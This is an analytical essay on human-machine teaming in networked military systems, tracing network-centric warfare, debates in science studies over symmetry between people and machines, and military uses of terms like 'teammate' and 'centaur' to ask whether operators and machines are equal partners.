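# Human-machine "cooperation" in networked military systems, and whether operators and machines are equal partners

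## How military networks brought people and machines into one system

Human-machine teaming is the usual military name for arrangements in which people and partly autonomous machines do a task together. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes an example from early October 2026, in which the pilot of a US Air Force F-22 fighter took control of a YFQ-44A jet drone while both aircraft were in the air. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave the drone high-level directives. Such drones are commonly called "wingmen", though the Tom's Hardware headline *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* puts the word in quotation marks. Among pilots, a wingman is a colleague who follows the leader's plan but also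 watches, judges and can speak up. Critics say that applying the word to a machine suggests a partner of equal standing and obscures who controls the machine, who makes decisions and who is responsible for the result, while defenders take the word to mean only a role in a formation.

The habit of describing people and machines as parts of one fighting system predates these drones, and much of it goes back to a 1990s American idea about networks.

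### Linking sensors, decision makers and weapons

Network-centric warfare is the idea that linking sensors, decision makers and weapons in one network multiplies fighting power. Alberts, Garstka and Stein gave an early book-length account in *Network Centric Warfare*, which a US Defense Department research programme published in 1999. The book is not doctrine, and a notice at the front attributes its opinions to the three authors. They wanted networks to produce shared awareness, faster command and "a degree of self-synchronization", and they expected these to increase combat power.

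To hit a target, someone or something has to detect it, identify it, decide to engage it, pass that decision to a weapon, and aim and fire, all before the target moves or hides. In the older, "platform-centric" arrangement, a single ship, tank or aircraft does most of this with its own equipment. It can therefore engage only targets that are within its weapon's range and that its own sensor shows well enough. If a fighter's missile flies farther than the crew can tell friend from foe, the crew can't use the extra range. A controller in a radar aircraft can help by radio, but the controller's picture is often good enough only to send the fighter in the right direction, and describing a crowded sky in words is slow. A digital data link sends the picture itself, so one crew can act on what another crew's radar has found.

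Alberts and colleagues illustrate the gain from sharing information with a calculation. If each of *n* independent sources has a 5 percent chance of holding a fact that a planner needs, the chance that at least one holds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 23 percent with five sources, 40 percent with ten and 72 percent with twenty-five. They admit that the example is over-simplified. It also leaves out the labour of finding the one useful report among twenty-five. Their better evidence is an Air Force experiment with F-15C fighters, in which data links carried information between pilots and raised the kill ratio by more than 100 percent.

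The next step is shared awareness, which *Understanding Information Age Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and colleagues, 2001) defines as a state in which two or more entities have a similar awareness of a situation. Putting the same map on every screen doesn't guarantee shared awareness, because training, language, culture and perceived interests all affect how people interpret the map. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they have to infer it from people's behavior and their answers to questions.

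In the last step, self-synchronization, units coordinate with each other without waiting for an order from above for each move. The 1999 account lists four ingredients: two or more well-networked entities, shared awareness, a set of rules, and some useful interaction between the entities. The rules describe the desired outcome in various situations, and shared awareness lets the units recognize which situation they are in. For example, if tanks report their fuel and ammunition automatically, a supply unit following an agreed rule can send more before the crews ask. A commander still sets the purpose and, in some of the versions that Alberts and colleagues describe in 2001, can also cancel a subordinate's decision in exceptional cases.

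The main example was Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, held in October 1998 alongside an annual exercise in Korea. The task was to stop hundreds of North Korean special-operations boats. Army helicopters, Navy patrol aircraft, gunships and carrier aircraft shared one operational picture and coordinated their attacks from the bottom up. According to Alberts and colleagues, the number of boats that got through fell by a factor of ten, and the force finished in half the usual time. They call this proof of the "enormous potential" of self-synchronization. That seems too strong, because the exercise mixed real and simulated forces and they give little detail about how the comparison worked. They are more careful elsewhere, and warn that networking a force without changing its organization and training could make it perform worse.

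### Nodes that sense, decide and act

The 1999 book makes this argument using a vocabulary that allows a radar, a headquarters and a missile battery to appear on the same diagram. It describes a network as nodes and the links among them, and says that "Nodes do things (sense, decide, act)". It also calls the nodes "battlespace entities", which a later chapter describes in more detail. Each entity can sense, decide or act, and its role at a given moment depends on which of these dominates.

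The definition of a sensor matters most for the dispute about partnership. Sensors are all the entities that contribute to awareness of the battle, "from satellites to 'eyes on the ground'". A satellite and a soldier with binoculars are therefore both sensors, because they do the same job. "Actors" are entities whose main function is to create combat power, by lethal or nonlethal means. "Decision makers" allocate resources, among other things, and work at every level of the organization.

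Alberts and colleagues say that they chose this abstract language to bring out the fundamentals. Their example is a Hawk anti-aircraft missile battery, whose commander traditionally has dedicated radars and sole control over the missiles. In a network, another commander with wider responsibilities could task the radars or the missiles when that made sense. The abstract language suits this argument because the argument is about ending exclusive ownership of equipment, so it makes no difference whether a given node is a person or a device.

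The text treats people and machines alike less than the diagrams suggest. It explicitly groups them together when it defines sensors, but its definition of decision makers doesn't mention machines. Its best example of exchangeable roles comes from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. One pilot, acting as forward air controller, had marked a target for a second pilot to strike. The second aircraft had already used its most suitable weapon, but the controller's aircraft still carried one. The pilots therefore swapped jobs. The strike pilot marked the target, and the controller attacked it and then returned to controlling. A critic who reads this literature as treating people and machines as interchangeable can point to its vocabulary, but this example doesn't support that reading, because both parties who swapped roles were human.

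Two other phrases offer the critic stronger support. Alberts and colleagues hypothesize that the full power of a network depends partly on decisions "inherently made by the network, or made collectively". They also call shared awareness of the battle "a type of collective consciousness", present at every relevant node rather than in one place. In context, the collective decisions appear to be the unplanned sum of what many units do, as with the aircraft hunting boats off Korea, and the passage does not assign any decision to a computer. Still, describing decisions as made by "the network" makes it easy to overlook the people who made them.

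### The insistence on human behaviour

The same three writers open their formal definition of the concept with the statement that it "is about human and organizational behavior". In an earlier chapter on myths, they deny that it means turning the battle over to "the network", or even relying more on automated tools, though they add that such tools have a definite place. They argue that the network's power comes from giving better information to all the decision makers in a battle instead of to a few at the top. They call knowledge of the battlespace "people-centric" because so much of it is tacit. An enemy's intentions and a town's customs need interpretation that a data link can't supply.

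The 2001 book develops this emphasis into a scheme of three domains. The physical domain contains ships, soldiers and cables, the information domain contains data and messages, and the cognitive domain contains awareness, understanding and decisions. Alberts and colleagues locate the cognitive domain "in the minds of the participants". A radar return, for example, begins in the physical domain, becomes data in the information domain, and becomes awareness only once a person has taken it in, filtered by their training and experience.

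According to the book, information can be shared between people, databases, or programs such as those for planning and fire control, but shared awareness and collaboration take place in the cognitive domain. These definitions imply, though the book doesn't spell it out, that two programs exchanging target coordinates are sharing information but not collaborating, unless one credits them with minds. The definitions also use the looser word "entities" throughout, so a reader who skips the part about minds could easily conclude that programs can collaborate.

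Self-synchronization does not require collaboration either. According to the book, a submarine that goes silent on a mission can't collaborate with anyone, but its crew can still fit their actions to those of other units if they keep track of the situation. This kind of coordination requires so little that a machine might achieve some of it, which is one reason the step from networked people to networked machines looked so small.

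### From carrying messages to doing tasks

That step had begun before either book appeared. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability links the radars and weapons of several ships and aircraft for air defence. Alberts and colleagues describe two ways of using it. In one, software shows the commander which ships could hit each incoming target, and the commander chooses when to engage and with what weapon. In the other, software matches weapons to targets itself, because time is short and there may be many decisions to make. Beyond some number of targets and weapons, a human decision maker is overwhelmed and assigns them badly or late.

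They expected more of this by the early 21st century, when networks would include "battlespace agents", automated processes such as expert systems or trained neural networks that would perform selected tasks for the people deciding and acting. These tasks would include directing sensors, turning a commander's intent into instructions, and drawing up and testing plans. How many decisions to delegate to such agents, they wrote, "will be hotly debated".

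Alberts and colleagues offered a rough way to settle the matter in 2001 by sorting decisions into types:

- In an automatable decision, good enough information already fixes the right answer. Their example is defence against ballistic missiles in wartime, which they thought might have to be fully automatic in order to be fast enough.
- In a simple decision, the options and the criteria are known, but a person must still judge whether the situation fits. Choosing whether to launch a contingency plan is one.
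- In a complex decision, people have to work out the options and the criteria themselves, and computers can only provide support.

According to the same chapter, better technology does not reduce the role of the commander and staff. This claim is easier to accept for complex decisions than for automatable ones, where people now contribute earlier, by writing the rules and deciding to switch the system on.

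Such a system is usually called autonomous, meaning that it can carry out a function without further human input once someone has activated it. A "fire-and-forget" missile, for example, pursues its target after launch without further guidance from the crew. The definition applies to a function, so the missile is autonomous only in its final pursuit. The 1999 book, by contrast, proposed making weapons less capable on their own by moving the intelligence from the missile into the network, so that a cheap weapon would "only need to know how to obey". Such a weapon might look intelligent even though most of the intelligence was elsewhere. The media scholar Christoph Ernst goes further and treats autonomy as an effect of the network.

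A second set of terms describes the person's role in the machine's decision to act. With a person *in the loop*, the machine can't act until someone approves, as when the air-defence commander above chooses the weapon. With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts unless someone stops it. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships tracks and fires at incoming missiles, and a sailor can stop it. With people *out of the loop*, the machine acts without anyone approving the action or stepping in to stop it. Israel's Harpy, an explosive drone, searches an area for radar signals and dives on their source.

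The middle position has a precedent among people. In 1979 the US Navy adopted "command by negation", under which F-14 crews could engage targets unless a commander directed otherwise. Alberts and colleagues trace the change to a 1978 exercise in which a shipboard controller steered the crews away from real attackers and toward targets that didn't exist. The crews understood the situation better than the controller, so the Navy let them decide when to engage. A sailor has a similar formal relationship with an automatic gun, but the Navy's reason for trusting an aircrew's judgement doesn't extend to the gun without further argument.

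Militaries first used uncrewed vehicles in the network to collect images from the air. When a Predator drone flew over Kosovo, people in one location operated it, analysts in several others studied its pictures, and the results went to command aircraft and then to the crews who attacked. People worked at nearly every node around the drone.

Crewed-uncrewed teaming, called "manned-unmanned teaming" in older texts, puts crewed and uncrewed vehicles into one formation or task. Losey (2022), in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, found that the Air Force saw it as the future of air combat, but that how pilots would control the drones was still an open question. The F-22 flight of October 2026 is an example of such teaming and partly answers that question. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, described the pilot's role as "airborne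 tactical control", a term that does not imply partnership.

For larger formations, planners use the term "combat cloud" for a military data network through which crewed and uncrewed systems share information and tasks. France, Germany and Spain planned one for their Future Combat Air System, a project to build a new fighter along with drones called "remote carriers". One drone in such a cloud might find a target, and a pilot many kilometres away might then assign that target to another drone. This arrangement keeps the sensor, decision maker and weapon of the 1999 scheme, but the sensor and the weapon can now both be uncrewed aircraft.

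## Four meanings of symmetry, and the argument that "cooperation" hides inequality

Alberts and colleagues count both a satellite and a soldier as "sensors", but the two can still differ in who gives orders to whom and in who faces an inquiry afterwards. Arguments about "cooperation" with machines tend to go wrong when "symmetry" or "equality" changes meaning partway through, so it helps to distinguish four meanings before looking at the critics' case.

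### A radar operator and a tracking program

A radar operator on a warship and a simple computer program can both track aircraft. Each turn of the antenna produces new echoes, some from aircraft and others from waves, birds or rain, and both must work out which one belongs to the aircraft that appeared a few seconds ago. The operator can mark each echo by eye and expect the next one a little farther along the same line. The program predicts the aircraft's next position from its last position and speed, picks the echo nearest to that prediction, corrects its estimate and repeats.

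Symmetry of method is the rule that a researcher should describe people and things in the same vocabulary. A researcher who follows it might write that the operator and the program each "hold" a track, "lose" it and "pick it up" again. This choice of wording doesn't commit the researcher to any view about whether the program understands anything or deserves the same treatment as the operator.

Symmetry of function is the claim that a person or a machine can fill the same role in a system. On this ship, the claim is true of supplying tracks, since a missile crew that needs an aircraft's position, course and speed can use a track from either an operator or the program. Even so, the program can keep hundreds of tracks at once, which no operator can. The claim is doubtful for judging an aircraft's intent. An operator may notice that a supposedly hostile aircraft is following an airline route,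 which the program will miss if nobody designed it to check. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore name the function.

Symmetry of authority, the claim that each party can direct, refuse or overrule the other, fails here. The operator can delete a track, change the settings or switch the program off. The program can't relieve the operator of duty, and it rejects a command only if someone designed it to. It does influence what the operator sees. If its filter removes slow echoes as clutter, a slow aircraft never reaches the screen, and the operator can't correct an omission that nobody can see. But heavy rain also influences what the operator sees, so this kind of influence doesn't amount to authority.

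Symmetry of responsibility is the claim that each party can be held to account for what is done. Suppose a false track leads the ship to fire on an airliner. Investigators can ask the operator for reasons, and a court can impose a punishment. Engineers can examine the program and the navy can correct or withdraw it, but those are repairs. Any blame for the program's error has to go to others, such as those who wrote it, approved it or relied on it. The crew can therefore say without contradiction that the program does the operator's job but isn't the operator's equal.

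### Scallops, fishermen and a single vocabulary

Symmetry of method comes from actor-network theory, an approach to studying science and technology that the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour helped develop in the 1980s. It describes the world as networks of people and things, and treats the capacity to act as a result of their connections.

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) complained that sociologists of science treated nature as uncertain and society as settled. They would stay neutral when two biologists disagreed, then explain the disagreement by social classes or professional norms, as though sociologists agreed about those. The sociologist David Bloor had already asked for symmetry between the two sides of a scientific controversy. Callon extended the demand to cover what the controversy was about. He said the observer must use "a single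 repertoire" for people, institutions and natural things, without changing registers when moving from the technical to the social.

The case was the decline of scallops in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, during the 1970s. Three researchers had seen Japanese growers raise scallop larvae on underwater collectors, sheltered from predators, and wanted to know whether this would work in France. For their plan to succeed, fishermen had to care about restocking the bay, scientific colleagues had to take an interest in the results, and the larvae had to anchor themselves to the collectors. Callon treats fishermen, colleagues and larvae alike, describing how the researchers assign each an identity and then have to get each to go along. The plan failed. Larvae stopped attaching in later trials and fishermen dredged the protected scallops, and Callon describes both as betrayals.

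Callon uses this vocabulary to study power and offers it as one of an infinite number of possible ones, though it can sound silly because a larva can't break a promise. The three researchers had defined everyone's problem so that the solution ran through their own research programme, which Callon calls making themselves an "obligatory passage point". By describing all the parties in the same terms, he showed that the arrangement was very unequal.

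Callon also forbids observers to simply repeat the analysis of the people they study. In a military network, those people are the officers and engineers who talk of "nodes" and "teammates", and a researcher would have to examine that language as part of the study. Actor-network theory therefore does not support the military vocabulary, even though the two can look alike.

### The quarrel of 1992

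Harry Collins and Steven Yearley, two British sociologists of science, thought that the extended rule defeated its own purpose. The title of their paper, *Epistemological chicken* (Collins and Yearley, 1992), refers to the game in which children dare one another to stay in the road as traffic approaches. They saw a similar contest in sociology, where each new school had given up more common sense than the last. They argued that treating things as actors, which looked like the most daring move yet, was a retreat. To report what the scallops did, a sociologist has to find out what they did, and marine biologists are the people with the standing to say. The sociologist can repeat the biologists' account or attempt amateur biology, and neither adds much.

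They made the same point about machines. Latour had written about a mechanical door closer as a stand-in for a human porter, and had gauged its contribution by imagining the work people would have to do without it. But engineers are the ones who can explain how a door closer works. Sociologists who count machines among the actors therefore give engineers the authority to say what machines do, after years of learning not to take such accounts at face value.

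In the same volume, Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, rejected the accusation that they had brought back naturalism, which lets nature settle scientific disputes, and technical determinism, which lets machines dictate social change. They replied that their critics recognised only one scale, from nature to society, and so assumed that anyone who stopped explaining things by society had to be explaining them by nature. Actor-network theory studies how people come to sort the world into nature and society. It also sets out to explain what biologists say about scallops and what engineers say about door closers.

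That answers Collins and Yearley's charge in principle, but the scallop study is still open to it in practice, because Callon treated the three researchers' statements as beyond dispute where nobody contradicted them. This is tolerable in a field where rivals speak up, but weapons development may have no such rivals. Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line* quotes a *New York Times* report on a test of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which broke off contact with its operators halfway through its flight and then selected one of three ships. The US military's research agency and the manufacturer, Lockheed, declined to explain how the weapon chooses targets, because the information is classified. An outsider who writes that "the missile decided" is therefore relying on what little the engineers have disclosed.

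In an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins 2018), Collins still blames the popularity of actor-network theory for an intellectual decline in the field. *What has become of critique* credits the approach with sensitivity to detail but objects that it overstates how fluid social structures are and gives up criticism for neutral description, which makes its vocabulary a poor fit for lasting inequalities and concentrations of power. This objection has more force for an armed service than for a scallop fishery, since rank and command are designed to last. Callon's rule does allow a researcher to describe rank, but the danger is that the researcher will describe it without criticizing it.

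### Suchman's account of asymmetry

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman accepts a good deal of actor-network theory, which makes her disagreement with it more useful to critics than a flat rejection would be. She spent twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center studying how people use machines. Suchman (1998) returned to machine agency ten years after first writing on it and reconsidered her earlier position on the boundary between people and machines. In a later book, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she asked how and when the categories "human" and "machine" become relevant, and which differences matter in a given case, instead of whether people and machines are the same or different.

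Suchman starts from the idea that people and machines constitute each other, meaning that what each is and can do depends partly on the other. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she takes an example from Dawn Goodwin's research on anaesthesia. During an operation, the work of keeping the patient alive gradually passes from the patient's body to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and then back. The capacity to sustain life doesn't belong to any one part of this arrangement. But the parts are not alike, because the anaesthetist has to read the signs, use judgement when something unexpected happens and give an account of what was done, while the patient is for a time almost wholly dependent.

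In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman argues that people and artefacts constitute each other, but not symmetrically, because people configure the arrangements that also shape them. On the warship, an operator who has always had a tracking program may never learn to join the echoes by eye, and the operator's complaints may lead engineers to rewrite the program, so each can partly shape the other. But the navy can decide to retrain the operator or rewrite the program, while the program can't make either decision.

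Suchman draws here on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that people set the boundary between humans and machines, that it has real consequences wherever they set it, and that "accountability is mandatory" for setting it. Suchman also takes up Alexandra Chasin's point that when designers present "smart" household and office machines as servants, they hide the people whose labour keeps the machines going, from programmers to the workers who make the chips. Calling a machine a servant can therefore hide as much as calling it a partner. A Predator drone over Kosovo, which relied on operators and analysts at several sites, fits Chasin's description rather well.

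### Human-machine autonomies

Suchman and the media scholar Jutta Weber applied these ideas to weapons in *Human–machine autonomies* (Weber and Suchman 2016). They start from the law of war, under which killing is lawful only if the attacker can distinguish combatants from non-combatants. Lethal autonomous weapons identify targets and open fire in ways that leave no room for deliberate human intervention. Opponents object that delegating responsibility for killing to machines is immoral and illegal, so their case depends on explaining how machines differ from people.

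Weber and Suchman want to strengthen that case by questioning the idea that autonomy is something an individual has, which the case usually leaves unexamined. They trace the idea through cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and behaviour-based robotics, in which a robot's behaviour emerges from its interaction with its surroundings. Both fields undermined the picture of a self-contained, rational individual. According to the opening of their paper, reproduced by Geographical Imaginations, both then rebuilt much of that picture in the design of supposedly intelligent, autonomous machines. Weber and Suchman develop the point by closely reading the Pentagon's 2013 roadmap for unmanned systems. A related article, *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, faults both promoters and critics of autonomous weapons for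 ignoring how problematic the concept of autonomy is for humans too.

Weber and Suchman instead treat autonomy as an effect of a particular configuration of people and machines. They ask for attention to "the inseparability of human-machine agencies in contemporary war fighting" and also to the need to mark out human agency and responsibility in law, politics and ethics. They therefore reject the inference that nobody is responsible for what happens because nobody acts alone.

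These demands are compatible because explaining how something came about is a different task from deciding who must answer for it. A road accident may result from a wet bend, a worn tyre and a tired driver, and a court can still hold the driver liable. The view doesn't supply a rule for where to draw the line. Suchman (2016) comes closest to one in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which proposes judging each configuration by the conditions it creates for human responsibility and accountability.

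In the same briefing, Suchman explains more precisely how human and machine autonomy differ. Military rules always leave gaps, which soldiers fill by judging the situation in front of them. A machine's designers have to specify unambiguously the conditions under which it should act. Suchman argues that nobody can do this for the rule that protects civilians. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who isn't a combatant, which gives a programmer no criteria to encode. She also warns against the phrase "sense, think and act", because it fits both a factory robot in a carefully arranged workspace and a soldier in a confused fight. The same warning applies to the description of network nodes that "sense, decide, act".

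This argument doesn't cover the Phalanx gun, because Suchman sets aside defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device. The contrast between judgement and explicit rules was also clearer in 2016 than it is now. Language models follow loosely worded instructions that nobody has broken down into conditions and actions, though Suchman had already objected that learning systems still depend on data in specified formats. Differences based on what machines can't do may shrink as machines improve, but better performance alone doesn't change who configures the arrangement or who answers for it.

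In a later chapter, published in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she extends "meaningful human control" from military operations to democratic governance. The term refers to a disputed standard for how much human judgement the use of force requires. On this wider view, the people accountable for a strike include those who authorised the war.

### The argument in five premises

Weber and Suchman direct their criticism at autonomy, and their argument does not depend on officers using the word "teammate". Critics of the cooperative vocabulary adopt their point that people and machines are asymmetric, and add that words like "cooperation" hide this inequality. The steps of the critics' argument are set out below, each with the strongest objection to it.

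1. Words such as "cooperation" and "teaming" present people and machines as partners on equal terms. Against this, human teams have captains and juniors, so calling a machine a teammate may give it a part in a task without implying anything about its standing.
2. Machines do not meet the conditions of partnership. A text from HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, casts doubt on the yardstick, because human autonomy also depends on external factors and people may not meet the ideal either.
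3. Control and decision are unequally divided between people and machines. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, a study of automation in therapy, hold that people and machines produce action jointly, which would leave no separate shares to compare.
4. Responsibility falls on people only. If action is joint, Kropp and Renner argue, responsibility arises within the whole arrangement, and nobody can assign it to separate actors, human or digital.
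5. The vocabulary leads people to overlook these differences. This is a claim about what people believe, and a pilot who calls a drone a wingman may know perfectly well who commands it.

Therefore, the critics conclude, the vocabulary hides an inequality that matters.

The conclusion follows only if "equal" means the same thing throughout the argument. If "teaming" implies only symmetry of function, as when a drone does a job that a second pilot used to do, the word is consistent with unequal authority and responsibility. The critics' argument works only if the vocabulary suggests equal authority or equal responsibility, and whether it does depends on how armed forces and their audiences use it.

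Defenders can't settle the dispute by pointing to a modest official definition, though, because a word can affect people who use it under pressure in ways its definition doesn't suggest. An officer might accept that "teammate" means a role in a task and still give a program's output the trust that a human teammate would have earned. The vocabulary would then be misleading even though the claim about equal terms was false, and critics could argue more simply that authority and responsibility are unequal and that the words make people forget it.

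The argument also depends less than it seems to on the premise about the conditions of partnership. The tracking program lacks authority because of how the navy has arranged things, regardless of what goes on inside the program. A far more capable machine that understood its orders and could explain its choices might still have no right to refuse an order. Someone who thinks machines will soon meet every condition of partnership can therefore accept that the present arrangement is unequal.

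The inequality matters to the critics because of two different harms. A commander may make the decision and let "the system" take the blame, or an operator may take the blame for something that the operator couldn't control. Either harm can occur without anyone calling the operator and machine equals. At a trade fair in Tel Aviv in 2014, according to a report that Geographical Imaginations quotes, Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries described a loitering munition, a weapon of the same kind as the Harpy, as one that "thinks and decides for itself". Jona counted it as an advantage that the operator doesn't have to deal with "all sorts of dilemmas". Jona thus attributed the whole decision to the weapon, rather than describing it as the operator's partner.

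## What military documents say about cooperation, collaboration and teaming

In November 2015 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, told the Reagan National Defense Forum that the Pentagon's big idea was "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". Later military writers adopted many of his terms, so his remarks are a good starting point for checking whether the vocabulary presents people and machines as equal partners.

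Work was explaining the Third Offset Strategy, which his department had announced a year earlier. An offset is a way of deterring a great power without matching it tank for tank. In the 1950s the United States relied on tactical nuclear weapons to deter an attack on Western Europe, and from 1975 it pursued precision-guided weapons. By 2015 it had to plan for opponents with as many guided weapons as its own forces, and Work hoped to find the next advantage in artificial intelligence and autonomy. In the transcript, the US Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, he divides the idea into five building blocks:

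- Learning machines respond to attacks that are too fast for people, such as cyber attacks or missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound.
- Human-machine collaboration means "allowing a machine to help humans make better decisions faster".
- Assisted human operations give soldiers wearable electronics and combat apps, and send a robot through a breach ahead of them.
- Human-machine combat teaming uses crewed and uncrewed systems together.
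- Autonomous weapons are the last block, which Work named without elaborating.

He wanted all five on a single network, much as Alberts and colleagues had wanted for sensors and weapons in 1999.

Work defined collaboration as a machine helping a person make decisions. His best example was the F-35 fighter, which gathers and analyses data and displays the result on the pilot's helmet. He did not call the display the pilot's equal, and he named people as the main American advantage.

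The overall label also covers more than this definition. A learning machine that stops a missile at Mach 6 acts before any operator could take part, yet Work included it under collaboration and teaming. The label is misleading here because it suggests that a person is involved when nobody is, not because it makes the machine look like an equal.

After the conference, Work described teaming to reporters more concretely, with an example he credited to Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon official. According to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, a pilot would have four uncrewed wingmen and six "knobs" for assigning them missions. One mission was to scan a sector and launch a weapon if an aircraft there gave no friend-or-foe signal. The pilot would choose the rule and the drone would apply it and fire, so these "wingmen" would be carrying out standing orders, although the orders would leave them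 a good deal to do.

### The centaur and the chess tournament

Two days after the speech, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the idea "centaur warfighting" in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015). The name comes from a form of chess in which a person and a program play on the same side.

In Greek myth, a centaur has a human head and torso on a horse's body. Breaking Defense compared the F-35 pilot to the human part and the aircraft to the horse, and described a pilot who also commands drones as one human leading a robotic herd. The image puts the person firmly in charge, since the horse's half has no head of its own. It may mislead by making control look effortless, because a centaur's legs, unlike a drone, can't misinterpret an order or lose a radio link. Some critics have answered with the minotaur, which has a bull's head on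 a human body, to suggest that the machine may end up directing the people.

Work and Scharre both took their evidence from chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and more powerful machines to win a "freestyle" tournament, which people and programs could enter in any combination. The former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with computers could outweigh both chess skill and computing power. Scharre went further and wrote that hybrid teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well".

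The chess half of that claim had good support between 2005 and 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams of humans and chess programs consistently took first place in eight freestyle tournaments during those years, although the programs were already stronger than any human. The human had the final say on each move.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then simulated such teams to see where the benefit came from. One player was Maia, a program that imitates human play at strong amateur level, and the other was Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When they disagreed, a manager program chose between their two moves. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, Maia alone averaged 0.40 against a common opponent and Leela alone 0.35. A manager that had learned from experience which player's move to choose in which positions raised the average to 0.54.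 An idealised manager that could simulate how each game would continue reached 0.80.

The advantage shrank as Leela became stronger. In the two most lopsided pairings, none of the practical managers could make the team better than Leela alone, though the idealised one could. The weaker player still had some useful moves to contribute, but the practical managers couldn't identify them. The experiment used an imitation of a human player, so it doesn't show how well a gifted person would do.

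Engines have since become far stronger than human players. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever. Under the usual rating formula, a player who is *D* points weaker can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, which for 800 points is about one point in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because engines and people get their ratings in separate pools.

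According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner usually decided which program to follow when programs disagreed, but engines have for years been too strong for this to help. A program now makes that choice. Scharre's claim about chess therefore no longer holds.

Work's definition of collaboration still holds, because it requires only that a player with an engine beat the same player without one. Scharre's slogan is true only if the pair beats the engine alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey covering 84 groups of chess studies, points out that improving a person's performance doesn't establish synergy between the person and the machine.

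None of this shows that armed forces would do better without people. In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas Work argued that algorithms built on old data would struggle against an enemy who keeps changing strategy. Supporting that argument requires evidence from warfare, which the 2005 tournament can't provide. Military writers still kept using the example. CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) repeats Kasparov's conclusion to argue for teaming people and computers throughout a battle network. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) still recommends the centaur for wargames, but also cites Kasparov's remark that stronger programs were reducing the human to "quality control".

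### Interdependence and complementary strengths

Later definitions are more careful than the slogans, but they don't agree with one another. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) is a guide written for two think tanks, Britain's Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) and the American Special Competitive Studies Project. It uses "collaboration" for mental tasks, especially making decisions, and "teaming" for complex tasks in physical space. CNAS similarly distinguishes software that supports decisions ("autonomy at rest") from robots ("autonomy in motion"). The Atlantic Council (2023), another Washington think tank, uses "teaming" for both. The same planning program can therefore be called a collaborator in one text and a teammate in another.

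For Kaushal and colleagues, teaming involves a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both the human and the machine. Suppose operators send a drone into defended airspace under certain rules of engagement. The operators limit what the drone may do, and the drone's own classification of targets may change what they decide next. Artillery doesn't qualify, because its users can predict what it will do and it produces no information of its own for them to consider. Full autonomy doesn't qualify either, because it lacks the interdependence that Kaushal and colleagues use to define teaming.

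This is a claim about mutual influence, and in the example the operators and the drone influence each other in different ways. The operators restrict the drone, and the drone informs the operators, as the warship's tracking program informs its crew. Kaushal and colleagues do use the word "symmetrical", but to describe two opposing armies with similar human-machine teams.

Military documents also expect people to do better at tasks that depend on context and creativity, and machines to do better at tasks that involve huge volumes of data or demand speed, precision or repetition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) offers the rule of thumb that the more clearly someone can write down a task's rules and goals, the better a machine is likely to do it. The ministry expected people to keep tasks longest where this is hard to do, such as when a soldier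 storming a building has to judge whether the figure ahead is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun.

Military documents that build on the complementary strengths of people and machines can still differ on how to divide the work. Kaushal and colleagues advise armed forces to delegate as much as possible to machines and to move people to the boundaries of what machines can do. The ministry warns against automating whatever is possible and leaving people the rest, because the resulting systems are likely to be cheap but less resilient. The two approaches would leave the operator with rather different jobs, and neither implies anything about whether operators and machines are equal in rank.

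The ministry defines human-machine teams as "the effective integration of humans and machines into our war fighting systems", which covers some very unequal arrangements. In trials the ministry cites, operators could handle four or five separate drones as long as none needed concentrated attention, but they could control 80 or more when the swarm appeared to them as a single entity. A swarm controlled in this way is better described as a powerful instrument than as a group of colleagues.

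The ministry is explicit that people should lead. The foreword to its document quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who said that people, not machines, fight wars. The document also applies mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. People would raise or lower a machine's level of automation as the situation changed, and assessing the risk "will remain a human responsibility".

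However, the ministry restricts the note to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and says that its assumptions and deductions will no longer be valid if machines approach general human ability. Its statement that no machine has ethical or legal autonomy also refers only to the era of narrow AI. The ministry therefore asserts human primacy for that era and doesn't argue that it must be permanent.

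### From tool to teammate

Calling a machine a teammate goes beyond saying that people depend on it. In *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) studied attitudes in the Australian Army through interviews with 17 serving officers and one senior civilian. The researchers expect autonomous systems to become as integral to military results as the soldiers beside them. They write that, "in a functional sense", such systems will stop being mere tools and become de facto team members.

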